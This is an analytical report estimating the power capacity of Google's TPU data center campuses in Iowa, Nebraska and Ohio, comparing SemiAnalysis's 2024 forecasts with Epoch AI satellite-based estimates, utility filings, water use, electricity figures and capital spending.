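# Estimates of Google's AI data center power and its multi-campus TPU clusters

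## What is being measured and what SemiAnalysis estimated in 2024

Google trains and runs its AI models, including Gemini, on chips it designs, housed in large data centers. The power capacity of those data centers is a fair measure of how much AI computing Google has, because it limits how many chips they can run. Google publishes its total electricity use each year but not the power capacity of its data centers, so outsiders have to estimate it.

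In *Multi-Datacenter Training*, an article published by the research firm SemiAnalysis on 4 September 2024, Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros reported that Google was assembling two groups of data center sites, one around Council Bluffs, Iowa, and Omaha, Nebraska, and the other around Columbus, Ohio. They expected each group to reach about 1 gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), and thought the sites in a group would be able to train one AI model together.

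Three questions are easy to confuse here: how much power each region has, how much of that power serves AI, and whether the sites work together on one training run (the weeks or months of computing in which a model learns from data). A region with a gigawatt of power can use half of it for ordinary cloud computing. Even a gigawatt of AI chips can be used only to answer users' questions, without the sites ever training a model together.

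Public statistics don't settle even the question of regional power. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) did not propose an annual survey of every US data center of 1 MW or more until 27 November 2026. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the agency would publish only aggregate results, so the public would not get a figure for Council Bluffs even if Google responded in full. EIA (2026) had started voluntary pilot surveys in March, asking each company about at least one data center, but it ran them in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, DC area, while the sites in question are in Iowa, Nebraska and Ohio. The agency told two senators in April that it planned a mandatory survey, as Senator Warren's office (2026) reported, but the November notice leaves open whether companies must answer. Edwards (2026), in *New bill would force large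 data centers to disclose power and water use*, described a bill from late October that would go further by requiring operators to disclose their energy use and whether the owners had signed nondisclosure agreements with public officials.

### Chips, campuses and megawatts

A Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is the AI chip that Google designs for its own data centers. Google joins TPUs into pods, which are blocks of chips on a dedicated high-speed network. A pod of the v5p generation has 8,960 chips and a pod of the newer Ironwood generation has 9,216, according to Google Cloud's *TPU machines in accelerator-optimized machine family*. Pods of the v6e generation are much smaller, at 256 chips. An Ironwood chip has 1,200 gigabytes per second of bandwidth to the rest of its pod, but only 12.5 gigabytes (100 gigabits) per second to the ordinary data center network. Bandwidth therefore drops steeply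 between pods, even within the same building.

A campus is a group of data center buildings on one site. A multi-campus cluster is several campuses connected so they can work on the same training run.

A campus's power can be measured in several ways. IT power is the capacity available to computing equipment, including servers, chips and networking. Facility power is IT power plus cooling, electrical losses and other overhead. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total energy use divided by that of its computing equipment, so a PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. IT power and facility power are both capacities, meaning the most a site can use. Average draw is the power it actually uses over a given period, which is lower.

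Take a campus with 100 MW of IT power and a PUE of 1.1. Running flat out, it needs 110 MW from the grid. If the computing equipment runs at 70% of its capacity on average, the campus draws 100 × 0.7 × 1.1 = 77 MW on average, or about 0.67 terawatt-hours over a year. So "100 MW", "110 MW" and "77 MW" can all be true of the same campus on the same day. (This assumes that the overhead shrinks in step with the computing, which is only roughly right.)

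IT power and average grid draw can also match by coincidence. In *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, a SemiAnalysis article from March 2024, Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros considered a cluster of 20,480 Nvidia H100 chips at 1,389 watts each, including each chip's share of the servers and network, for a total of 28.4 MW of IT power. They then assumed 80% utilization and a PUE of 1.25, which cancel out because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, so their figure for average grid draw was about the same, at 28 to 29 MW.

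The 70% in the first example is the least certain input because it depends on what the computers are doing. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2024), in *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1*, put typical use at 50 to 60% of capacity for cloud computing and above 80% for AI training. At those rates, the same 100 MW campus would draw 55 to 66 MW as a cloud site and more than 88 MW as a training site. Estimating capacity from total electricity use therefore requires knowing the mix of work, which is also disputed.

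Google publishes a PUE for nearly every campus in the two regions. *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* lists PUEs for the latest twelve months of 1.11 and 1.08 for two facilities in Council Bluffs, 1.05 for Omaha, 1.09 for Papillion (a town just outside Omaha), and between 1.04 and 1.06 for Columbus, Lancaster and New Albany in central Ohio. Lincoln, Nebraska, is not on the list; Google adds a data center only once it reaches stable operations. PUE is a ratio, so a 10 MW campus and a 1,000 MW campus could both have a PUE of 1.06.

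PUE is also flawed because it counts the fans inside servers as computing equipment, as SemiAnalysis analysts have pointed out more than once. Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2024 that fans used over 15% of the power in an air-cooled H100 server and under 5% in a liquid-cooled one. PUE therefore makes air-cooled sites look more efficient than they are. Google cools its TPUs with liquid, so its published PUEs are a better guide to the power that reaches the chips than most companies' are.

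### The September 2024 estimates

These are the checkable claims about Google's capacity, with the date each applies to and the measure, if the analysts named one.

| Where | Estimate or forecast | Date | Measure named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google as a whole | More than 1 GW of liquid-cooled TPUs | September 2024 | "AI chip capacity" |
| Western Council Bluffs | Close to 300 MW | September 2024 | "IT capacity" |
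| Papillion | More than 250 MW | 2023 | "capacity" |
| Council Bluffs and Papillion together | Above 500 MW, a "large portion" of it for TPUs | 2023 | "capacity" |
| Council Bluffs, Omaha, Papillion and Lincoln | One gigawatt-scale AI training cluster | By 2026 | None |
| Lincoln | Google's largest individual site | No date | None |
| Three campuses around Columbus | 1 GW in total | End of 2025 | None |
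| A campus shown in a picture, without a name in the text | Close to 300 MW, rising to 500 MW | 2024, then 2025 | "power capacity" |

The first row covers all of Google's sites, so it can't be added to the regional figures. In Iowa and Nebraska, three of the four campuses are about 15 miles from each other, and the fourth, Lincoln, is about 50 miles away. Patel and colleagues wrote that Google was upgrading these sites with high-bandwidth fiber and more than doubling capacity around Council Bluffs. That fits an increase from somewhat over 500 MW to about a gigawatt. In Ohio, they named only New Albany, which they said already had three generations of TPUs. The other two campuses are presumably Columbus and Lancaster, the only other central Ohio sites on Google's PUE list.

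SemiAnalysis also forecast that Google would be able to do gigawatt-scale training runs across several campuses in 2025. This is a stronger claim than forecasting a gigawatt of data centers, because the power, the TPUs and the connections between campuses would all have to be in place that year.

SemiAnalysis was more careful about joining Iowa and Nebraska to Ohio. It wrote that the two regions "could" be interconnected to supply several gigawatts for training a single model, but did not report that Google planned this. By contrast, it described linking very large campuses across the country as OpenAI and Microsoft's plan.

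Patel and colleagues thought Google had the most advanced computing systems in the world in 2024, but their main argument was that it would lose this lead. They were surprised that Google's long-term plans were much less aggressive than those of OpenAI and Microsoft. They wrote that Microsoft's Wisconsin campus would eventually be larger than all of Google's Ohio sites combined, and they expected Microsoft and OpenAI to be the first to have a computing system of several gigawatts.

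### Where the numbers come from

The figures come from the Datacenter Model, a database that SemiAnalysis sells. In an early description of the product, SemiAnalysis wrote that it tracked more than 4,000 data centers using property records, power usage, satellite images and freedom-of-information requests. The count was over 5,000 in the September 2024 article and has since passed 6,000.

The current product page for SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model* describes how the analysts track a site from bare land to working computers. They use property records and permits to find projects before construction starts. They then follow grading, foundations and steel in repeated satellite images, which they read partly with image-recognition software. Once a building has its shell, they estimate its design capacity from the roofline, the rows of backup generators and the size of the cooling plant.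 When the site connects to the grid, they also use utility filings and records of power use. Finally, they compare the total with their own estimates of how many AI chips each company has received and how much power those chips need.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues analyzed a Microsoft site in a way that illustrates how power can be estimated from images. Each building covers about 250,000 square feet. The analysts counted five data halls per building and four generators per hall, and they believed that each hall had 9.6 MW of IT power, or 48 MW per building. The generators were 3 MW units, so each hall had 12 MW of generator capacity. The 2.4 MW beyond the IT power presumably covers cooling, losses and some reserve.

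Estimates based on counting transformers can be wrong if the observer misjudges how many are spares. In an example from the same source, a campus with a peak of 150 MW might have two large transformers of about 80 MW each, or three if the operator wants a spare. An observer who sees three and assumes no spare will estimate the campus at 240 MW.

Outsiders can't tell whether SemiAnalysis made a mistake of this sort at Council Bluffs or Papillion. The firm supplies its model as an Excel workbook to paying institutions, and a newsletter subscription does not include it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* contrasts SemiAnalysis with Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that publishes its method along with its site estimates (237 MW of IT power for the eastern Council Bluffs campus, in Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs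 (East)* (2026)). SemiAnalysis's September 2024 article gives a figure of "close to 300MW" with no margin of error, and readers can't tell whether it is based on a utility record, a permit or a count of cooling towers.

SemiAnalysis does have an incentive to make its estimates accurate. Its customers include the biggest cloud companies, and any that buy the model can check its estimates for their own sites against their actual figures. However, the results of any such checks aren't public.

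### What the wording leaves open

The choice between IT power and facility power matters least, because it changes the figures by only about a tenth. Patel and colleagues switched between "power capacity" and "IT capacity" without explanation, and didn't say which measure they used for the two gigawatt forecasts. They most likely meant IT power, because that is what the model tracks. With a PUE of 1.1, a gigawatt of IT power requires 1.1 GW of facility power. If the gigawatt is facility power instead, about 0.91 GW is left for the computers.

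"By 2026" is vaguer because it could mean before the year began or during it, and a campus under construction can change a lot in twelve months. The article also places Papillion in Iowa at one point, though it is in Nebraska. The error doesn't affect the estimate, but it could confuse someone looking for the permits.

The share of power that serves AI is much less certain. Patel and colleagues said that a "large portion" of the 500 MW in Council Bluffs and Papillion went to TPUs, which could mean 40% or 90%. They also said that significant capacity in western Council Bluffs served traditional workloads, though they believed one building there held a vast number of TPUs. Satellite images can't settle this because the chips are indoors. Yet in their forecast, they added up all four campuses and called the total an AI training cluster.

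In a later ranking of the largest AI data centers, from around the start of 2026, SemiAnalysis put Google's Columbus sites above 1 GW, with about 500 MW of that for AI, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, an industry newsletter article. If that split is right, only about half of the Columbus capacity is for AI. The ranking draws on the same private model as the 2024 forecast, so it doesn't independently confirm that forecast.

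## Satellite images and permits for each campus

Epoch AI provides the best public check on the 2024 forecasts. It estimates the IT power of Google's campuses building by building and publishes the satellite observations it relies on. Most of its Google estimates start from a count of cooling towers.

### From cooling towers to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves it as heat, so the cooling plant limits how much computing a building can do. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the analysts identify the type of cooling from high-resolution images, then count the cooling units and the fans on each one. They estimate the capacity of one unit from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans, using relationships they found in the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Two formulas then give the power:

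IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The first formula includes an overhead because the cooling plant has to remove heat from power supplies and lighting as well as from the IT equipment. Peak PUE is facility capacity divided by IT capacity. The default peak PUE for Google is 1.2, above its 2025 average PUE of 1.09, partly because cooling takes more power on hot days.

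In the worked example, a building on Google's Omaha campus has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. The model estimates that they provide 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit document lists a nominal flow of 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute corresponds to 4,396 watts of cooling, so that flow provides about 212 MW, within 1% of the model's estimate.

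Yet Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts each building at only 79 MW of IT power. Cooling capacity should lie between IT power and facility power, so at a peak PUE of 1.2, 210.5 MW of cooling should correspond to 175 to 210 MW of IT power. Neither the methodology nor the Omaha page explains the gap. One guess is that some towers are spares and the rest run well below their nominal rating. Epoch AI acknowledges that real cooling capacity can be half what its model predicts, depending on operating conditions, and five of the seven towers at half capacity would remove about 75 MW of heat.

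Nine buildings in Iowa and Nebraska have the same 79 MW figure. At 175 MW each, the region would have about 1.7 GW of IT power instead of 0.85 GW.

Several other clues favor the lower figure. Epoch AI found that the third building in eastern Council Bluffs has 34 backup generators. If they are 3 MW units, like those at the Microsoft site described earlier, they can supply 102 MW, slightly more than the roughly 95 MW that a building with 79 MW of IT power needs in total. In Ohio, Epoch AI's *Google Columbus* draws on a transmission line notice for a 100 MW expansion of the campus, which the analysts assign entirely to one new building. Dividing by 1.2 gives 83 MW of IT power, close to the 86 and 87 MW they estimate for the previous two buildings. In 2024, Patel and colleagues described a Google cooling system that served three buildings and could remove close to 200 MW of heat, or about 67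 MW per building.

Electricity demand around Omaha also supports the lower estimate of 79 MW per building. OPPD, the public utility that serves Omaha and Papillion, has reported growth of about 500 MW since 2020 across all its customers. By the end of 2025, Google had five newer buildings running on its campuses there. At 175 MW of IT power each, they would have had more than 1 GW of facility power. Large AI data centers typically use 60 to 80% of their capacity on average, according to Epoch AI, so the five buildings would have drawn over 600 MW, more than the utility's entire growth. At 79 MW each, they would have drawn 280 to 380 MW. The comparison is loose because new buildings can take a while to fill with equipment, but together with the other clues, it makes 79 MW much more believable than 175 MW.

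### How wrong the estimates could be

Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a campus listed at 237 MW, that means an 80% chance that the true figure is between 169 and 332 MW.

Where the analysts could check the model's predictions against another figure, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the predictions were 77% to 118% of that figure. This is weaker support than it looks, because the errors were larger at first and the analysts used the same comparisons to tune the model. They also made at least one much larger error, at Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin. They mistook air-cooled condensers there for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. This kind of mistake is less likely at Google's campuses, where images show vapor rising from the towers and the Omaha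 and Papillion permits give details of them.

When separate estimates are added up, their errors partly cancel only if they are independent. Google uses much the same building at each campus, so an error in one estimate probably recurs in the others. If the 79 MW figure is 20% too high, that error recurs all nine times the figure is used. It is therefore safer to assume that the factor of 1.4 applies to a region's total as much as to a single campus.

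### The totals for each region

The table gives IT power in megawatts. The figures come from the Omaha, Columbus and Council Bluffs pages already mentioned, and from Epoch AI's *Google New Albany*, *Google Lancaster*, *Google Papillion* and *Google Lincoln*. The facility power rows show the totals multiplied by 1.2.

| Campus | End of 2025 | Early July 2026 | Projected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
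| New Albany | 333 | 333 | 333 |
| Columbus | 216 | 303 | 386 (July 2027) |
| Lancaster | 137 | 137 | 137 |
| Ohio, IT power | 686 | 773 | 856 |
| Ohio, facility power | 823 | 928 | 1,027 |
| Council Bluffs (east) | 158 | 237 | 237 |
| Omaha | 158 | 237 | 395 (July 2028) |
| Papillion | 237 | 237 | 237 |
| Lincoln | 0 | 141 | 283 (October 2027) |
| Iowa and Nebraska, IT power | 553 | 852 | 1,152 |
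| Iowa and Nebraska, facility power | 664 | 1,022 | 1,382 |

Applying the factor of 1.4 to the whole sum gives a July 2026 range of 552 to 1,082 MW of IT power for Ohio and 609 to 1,193 MW for Iowa and Nebraska.

The projections leave out several buildings. New Albany's fifth building had all its cooling towers by May 2026, and Epoch AI expected it to start operating about three months later, but the page's September update doesn't count it in either the current or the projected figure. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* shows no change to any of the seven campuses between 19 October and 6 November. The previous two buildings at New Albany added 78 and 111 MW. A fifth building of similar size would bring Ohio to between 850 and 885 MW of IT power, or slightly over 1 GW of facility power.

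New Albany may also have had less cooling than usual that summer. According to Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*, neighbors complained about the noise from 28 cooling tower fans that Google switched on in July 2025, and the company agreed to take the towers down and rebuild them between June and August 2026. If each tower has two fans, as in Omaha, 28 fans would be enough for two buildings.

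Google had two more buildings under construction in Papillion in May, and it has cleared land in eastern Council Bluffs for what look like another two. At 79 MW each, the four would add 316 MW.

The table also omits most older buildings, because Epoch AI focuses on data centers that opened in 2024 or later. The biggest omission is western Council Bluffs, which Patel and colleagues put at close to 300 MW. According to an entry in D-C Radar's *Every data center we're tracking*, which appears to reproduce Epoch's text, Epoch left it out because the newer eastern buildings probably hold most of the AI computing.

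Epoch's data probably has a smaller omission at New Albany. Google opened its first data center there in 2019, but Epoch's history of the campus begins with land clearing in 2021. Measured AI counts six operating buildings, and Epoch counts four.

### How the 2024 forecasts turned out

SemiAnalysis expected the three Ohio campuses to reach 1 GW by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's figures add up to 686 MW of IT power, almost a third less. If New Albany has two older buildings of 67 to 78 MW each, like its first few newer ones, the total rises to 820 to 842 MW, or roughly 1 GW of facility power. The forecast would then be about right for facility power but 19 to 22% too high for IT power, which the analysts most likely meant. The uncertainty in Epoch's estimates is easily large enough to explain that gap.

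The forecast that Iowa and Nebraska would reach a gigawatt by 2026 was more accurate. Including the 300 MW in western Council Bluffs, the region had about 850 MW of IT power at the end of 2025 and 1,150 MW in early July 2026, so it passed a gigawatt around June 2026. The forecast was right if "by 2026" meant during the year, and somewhat early if it meant by New Year's Day. But the forecast was for an AI training cluster, and the newer buildings had only 852 MW in July. Reaching a gigawatt for AI by then would have required all of that plus half of the western buildings' capacity, and Patel and colleagues said that significant capacity in the west went to traditional workloads.

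For Papillion, the two firms agree on the size and disagree on the date. SemiAnalysis gave more than 250 MW for 2023, while Epoch AI has 79 MW that year and 237 MW only from August 2024. (Its timeline stays at 79 MW in February 2024 even though the analysts assumed a second building was running by then, so the date is soft.)

SemiAnalysis also forecast that an unnamed campus would grow from nearly 300 MW in 2024 to 500 MW in 2025. The forecast was close whether the campus was New Albany or Council Bluffs. If New Albany's older buildings are as large as assumed above, it grew from about 290 MW in September 2024 to about 480 MW at the end of 2025. Council Bluffs fits almost as well, growing from 300 MW to 458 MW with both halves included.

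Lincoln is still one of the smallest sites, although SemiAnalysis said it would be Google's largest individual site. It has had 141 MW since May 2026, and Epoch AI projects 283 MW for October 2027, when Columbus should have 386 MW. Columbus may not be the largest either, since a September 2026 copy of Epoch's data published by Globaia lists Google's campus in Pryor, Oklahoma, at 368 MW.

The Lincoln forecast had no date, though, and Google plans well over two buildings at the site. Google's land use application to the Army Corps of Engineers divides construction into seven phases. If each phase were one 141 MW building, the finished campus would total almost 1 GW, similar to the 800 to 1,000 MW designs that Cleanview's *Google Is Considering Natural Gas Without Carbon Capture* found for newer Google campuses.

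### Utility and grid records

Grid filings are useful because they don't depend on cooling towers. Their main weakness is that utilities often withhold the customer's name. PJM's *AEP Supplemental Projects* (2023), the regional grid operator's slides on the utility AEP's plans, describes a customer in south Columbus that wanted additional connections and would need about 200 MW at first and up to 675 MW eventually. The location fits Google's campus on South High Street, but the slides don't identify the customer.

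If the customer is Google, the Columbus campus could grow to about 560 MW of IT power (675 / 1.2), almost 50% more than Epoch's projection for 2027. The 675 MW is a maximum that customers can take years to reach, or never reach.

The slides are less useful for New Albany, where they list six requests with eventual peaks of 125 to 290 MW. Amazon and Meta also have large sites in the area, and two of the six requests appear to be from the data center operator QTS, judging by the project names.

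AEP's total for central Ohio gives a rough upper limit on Google's load there. According to Measured AI, data centers in the area accounted for about 600 MW of load in 2024, up from about 100 MW in 2020. Epoch's figures imply that Google's newer buildings had about 330 MW of facility power at the end of 2024. At 60 to 80% use, they would have drawn 200 to 265 MW, leaving about 335 to 400 MW for other companies and Google's older buildings. Epoch's estimates are therefore consistent with AEP's total, though a wide range of other estimates would be too.

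Lincoln should eventually provide a much better test because Google's load is so large compared with the rest of the city's. OPPD puts Lincoln's summer peak at roughly 900 MW. An executive of the city's utility said in Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska utilities dealing with energy growth* that demand there historically grew by about 0.4% a year, which is under 4 MW. Google's first building alone could need 169 MW, or more than 40 years of normal growth. Once it is full, the utility's annual peak should show whether 141 MW of IT power is about right.

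Under a 2024 agreement, Google supplies the utility OPPD with capacity from a 600 MW wind farm. That figure is the wind farm's size and is a poor measure of how much power the campuses use.

### How much of the power serves AI

SemiAnalysis ranked Google's two regions as the largest AI data centers around the start of 2026, but Epoch AI's latest top five includes no Google campus. The five are Colossus 2 in Memphis (1,246 MW), the Amazon campus in Indiana that serves Anthropic (1,037 MW), OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas (824 MW), Meta's Prometheus in Ohio (676 MW) and Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Atlanta (636 MW).

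Most of this difference comes from what each firm counts as one data center. As Data Center Richness explained, SemiAnalysis ranks groups of linked campuses as well as single ones. Epoch generally groups buildings only if they are less than 10 kilometers apart. If Epoch treated each Google region as one site, the Iowa and Nebraska region would rank third at 852 MW and Ohio fifth at 773 MW.

Microsoft is on course to overtake Google's Ohio sites, as SemiAnalysis predicted in 2024. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* projects 2,263 MW for Microsoft's Wisconsin campus in 2028, more than twice the projected total for Google's three Ohio campuses.

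The two firms also disagree about how much of the power is for AI. SemiAnalysis counted about half of Columbus's gigawatt as AI. Neowin's *These are the biggest AI data centers owned by Big Tech*, which draws partly on SemiAnalysis, gives the same split for the Omaha region and warns that its numbers are "ballpark". Measured AI gives nearly identical figures for central Ohio without citing a source. All of these figures could easily come from one estimate.

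Epoch appears to count all the IT power in Google's newer buildings as AI capacity. But according to the notes in Globaia's copy of the data, it counts only about 44% of the IT power at Amazon's New Albany campuses, based on the types of computers Amazon rents out there. Epoch's pages on the seven Google campuses mention no such reduction.

Epoch's chip estimates can't show whether a building holds TPUs or ordinary servers, because the analysts usually derive them from the building's power, which would give the same number of TPUs in either case. They divide the building's IT power by 1.74 times the power of one chip, where the factor of 1.74 covers the rest of the server and other computing equipment. They choose the type of chip from estimates of what Google was receiving about a quarter before the building opened.

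The computing estimates depend heavily on the assumed chips. Epoch measures AI computing in H100-equivalents, where one equals the peak 8-bit speed of an Nvidia H100 chip. Eastern Council Bluffs, Omaha and Papillion all have 237 MW, but their estimates are 339,000, 199,000 and 101,000 H100-equivalents because the analysts assign newer and more efficient chips to buildings that opened later. Epoch AI's *Google New Albany* now lists 324,000 H100-equivalents and 333 MW for the campus, compared with 207,000 and 339 MW in an earlier version. Epoch names Google DeepMind, Google's AI research lab, as a possible user of five of the seven campuses, and labels this "speculative" each time.

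Some of the Ohio capacity probably isn't for AI. Google has run a cloud region in Columbus since 2022, and its central Ohio sites also handle Search, Gmail, Maps and YouTube, according to Measured AI. SemiAnalysis's figure of 500 MW, if right, was about 73% of the 686 MW in the newer Ohio buildings at the end of 2025. AI's share of Ohio's power could therefore be anywhere from about 500 MW to nearly all of the 686 MW, before allowing for errors in the power estimates. Measured AI's forecast that the region will reach 1 GW for AI by the end of 2026 looks too high, because Epoch's figures total less than 900 MW of IT power even with New Albany's fifth building.

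In Iowa and Nebraska, the estimates for the start of 2026 nearly agree. Neowin's estimate is more than 500 MW for AI, and the newer buildings in Epoch's data had 553 MW. Much of the other half of the gigawatt in Neowin's estimate is presumably in western Council Bluffs.

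## Google's electricity use, spending and chips

Company-wide figures limit estimates of the total power at Google's sites, though they can't show how much of it is in Ohio or Iowa. The *Alphabet investor presentation* (2026), from June, gives the length of the company's fiber network (10 million kilometers) and the number of its data centers (over 30), but no capacity in gigawatts. Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in July that the company was short of computing capacity, but he didn't give a figure in gigawatts either (*Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026). The total therefore has to be estimated indirectly, from electricity use, spending or the number of AI chips.

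### Electricity

Google's data centers used 42,415,800 megawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, or 42.4 terawatt-hours (TWh). The figure comes from the company's own accounts, which outside accountants checked in Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report*. Electricity use rose 38.4% from 2024, according to S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026). A year has 8,760 hours, so the average draw was:

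42,415,800 MWh / 8,760 hours = 4,842 MW, or about 4.8 GW

If the data centers used 60 to 80% of their capacity on average, as large AI sites typically do, they had 6.1 to 8.1 GW of facility power. At 50%, which is closer to ordinary cloud computing, they would have had 9.7 GW.

The average also understates the draw at the end of the year, because Google's electricity use was growing fast. If the draw grew steadily at 38% a year, it had reached about 5.7 GW by the end of December, which would imply 7.1 to 9.5 GW of facility power. This range is a better comparison for Epoch's estimates for the end of 2025. The newer buildings in the two regions had about 1.5 GW of facility power at that point, or 16 to 21% of Google's total.

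Where Google rents space in a data center that another company runs, its total includes the electricity used by its own computers but not by cooling and other overhead. Google reports the emissions from that overhead separately, at 555,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent. At the average carbon intensity of Google's purchased electricity, about 0.35 tons per megawatt-hour, this would be 1.6 TWh, or 0.2 GW on average, which is small compared with the total.

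A much bigger limitation is that the total covers Search, YouTube and ordinary cloud computing as well as AI, and Google doesn't publish a breakdown.

At Google's average PUE of 1.09, about 4.4 GW of the 4.8 GW reached computing equipment. From July to September 2025, when cooling is hardest, Google reported a PUE of 1.14 for its first Council Bluffs facility, 1.07 for Columbus, and 1.04 for Omaha and Lancaster. These are three-month averages, so PUE was higher on the hottest afternoons. Still, Epoch's default peak PUE of 1.2 looks high for the newer sites. A peak PUE of 1.1 would raise its estimate from 83 to 91 MW for the Columbus building behind the 100 MW grid expansion.

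### Water as a check on heat

Google's cooling towers remove heat by evaporating water, and each US gallon that evaporates carries away about 2.5 kilowatt-hours. The company publishes its water consumption by location, so one can estimate a campus's heat output from its water use. Google consumed 1,346 million gallons at Council Bluffs in 2025. If all of it evaporated, it removed 3.4 TWh of heat, an average of 384 MW.

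The table repeats the calculation for the other campuses. The last column gives Epoch's figure for the newer buildings. The Council Bluffs figure also includes the 300 MW that SemiAnalysis estimated for the western half.

| Location | Water consumed in 2025 (million gallons) | Average heat removed (MW) | Estimated IT power, end of 2025 (MW) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Council Bluffs | 1,346.0 | 384 | 458 |
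| Papillion | 548.2 | 156 | 237 |
| Omaha | 183.9 | 52 | 158 |
| New Albany | 835.7 | 238 | 333 |
| Lockbourne (presumably the Columbus campus) | 359.5 | 103 | 216 |
| Lancaster | 135.8 | 39 | 137 |

At a PUE of 1.1, computing equipment produced about 350 MW of the heat at Council Bluffs, or 76% of the estimated IT power. The true share is probably higher, because some heat leaves as warm air without evaporating water, especially in an Iowa winter. Even 76% is high for a campus that does plenty of ordinary cloud work, so the estimates for Council Bluffs look about right or somewhat too low. If they are too low, the error is more likely in the estimate for the western half, where the 300 MW figure dates from September 2024.

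Water use at Google's Papillion data center suggests that the company's standard building has 79 MW of IT power rather than 175 MW. The amount of water used implies that computing equipment there gave off about 143 MW of heat. That would be 60% of the site's capacity at 79 MW per building, which is normal, but only 27% at 175 MW.

By the same reasoning, Omaha and Lancaster were running at only about 30% of their estimated capacity. They may have been partly empty or lost more of their heat to dry air, or Epoch's estimates may be too high. Water use alone isn't enough to tell which. Across all of Google's data centers, the heat removed by evaporation equals only 62% of the electricity used, partly because some sites, such as Hamina in Finland, consume almost no fresh water. High water use is therefore good evidence of a large heat load, but a site that uses little water may still have one.

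Google's figures also have errors. The company calculates water consumption as intake minus discharge, and it estimates some of the discharges. Some of the water goes to uses other than cooling.

### Why 12 GW of clean energy is a different quantity

Google signed contracts for over 12 GW of clean energy in 2025. That figure is the capacity of the energy projects, not of Google's data centers. It includes power purchase agreements, energy storage and deals in which Google receives environmental certificates, according to a footnote in Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026). Many of the projects don't exist yet, and wind and solar farms produce far less than their capacity on average.

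Brandt (2026) wrote in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* that the 12 GW, once operational, would be roughly enough to power a country the size of Greece. Greece used about 48 TWh in 2024, an average of 5.5 GW, which is less than half of 12 GW. From 2010 to 2025, Google signed contracts for nearly 35 GW. If that were data center capacity, the company would have used only 14% of it in 2025.

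A contract for one power plant can be slightly more informative. S&P Global describes Google's 25-year deal for 615 MW from the Duane Arnold nuclear plant near Cedar Rapids, Iowa, starting with the plant's planned restart in 2029. A nuclear plant runs nearly all the time, so 615 MW of nuclear capacity can supply far more electricity than 615 MW of solar panels. Google intends to use the power for its AI and cloud operations in Iowa, but the deal doesn't show how much Council Bluffs will use.

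S&P Global also forecasts that Google's data center capacity will grow more than 55% by 2030. The forecast may be only for Iowa, as its wording is ambiguous. If it covers all of Google's data centers, it looks low, because electricity use had just grown 38% in a year.

### Capital spending

Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent about $91 billion on property and equipment in 2025, based on the quarterly figures and growth rates in Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026). In July 2026, Alphabet raised its 2026 spending plan from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion, according to CBINEWS's *Alphabet再上调AI基建支出，股价盘后下跌* (2026). It had spent $132 billion by the end of September, so it needs to spend another $63–73 billion in the last quarter to meet the plan.

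Converting this to power requires a cost per gigawatt. Epoch AI estimates that the eastern Council Bluffs campus cost $9.0 billion for 237 MW of IT power, or $38 billion per GW. At that price:

2025: $91 billion / $38 billion per GW = 2.4 GW

2026: $205 billion / $38 billion per GW = 5.4 GW

These spending figures are not forecasts of how much capacity Google will open. Alphabet pays for land, buildings and equipment before a data center starts operating, so some of the 2026 spending is for sites that will open in 2027 or later. The money also pays for offices, network cables and ordinary servers, and replacing an old server may add little or no power.

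The cost of TPUs, however, could raise the estimate. Google designs its own chips and so avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin on them. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent only $12 to 13 billion on TPU chips in 2025, though the servers, networks and buildings around them cost several times more. If the estimate of $38 billion per GW assumes prices closer to Nvidia's, Google gets more power for its money. At $30 billion per GW, the 2025 spending would buy 3.0 GW and the 2026 spending up to 6.8 GW.

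Electricity use can test the conversion from spending to IT power. Google's data centers used 11.8 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024, according to New Project Media's *Google’s global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* (2026), so their average draw rose by 1.35 GW. With a PUE of 1.09 and 60 to 80% utilization, that corresponds to 1.5 to 2.1 GW of new IT power, less than the 2.4 GW that the 2025 spending implies.

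Timing may explain the gap. A rise from one year's average to the next mostly reflects capacity that opened between the middle of the first year and the middle of the second. From July 2024 to June 2025, Alphabet spent about $67 billion, enough for 1.8 GW at $38 billion per GW. This match is closer than such a rough method would be expected to give, since it assumes that equipment starts running as soon as Alphabet pays for it.

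The same calculation gives a rough prediction for 2026. Alphabet spent $132 billion from July 2025 to June 2026, enough for 3.5 GW of IT power. That would raise Google's average draw in 2026 by 2.3 to 3.0 GW, to between 7.1 and 7.9 GW. The prediction will be too high if equipment now costs more per gigawatt or takes longer to install. Google's next environmental report should show how close the prediction was.

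Capital spending also doesn't include computing that Google rents from others. CBINEWS reported that Google had agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month to use its AI chips, and that it planned to rent more capacity in the third quarter of 2026.

### Chips

Epoch AI estimates that Google owned roughly 5 million H100-equivalents of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, more than any other company. Most of it was in TPUs.

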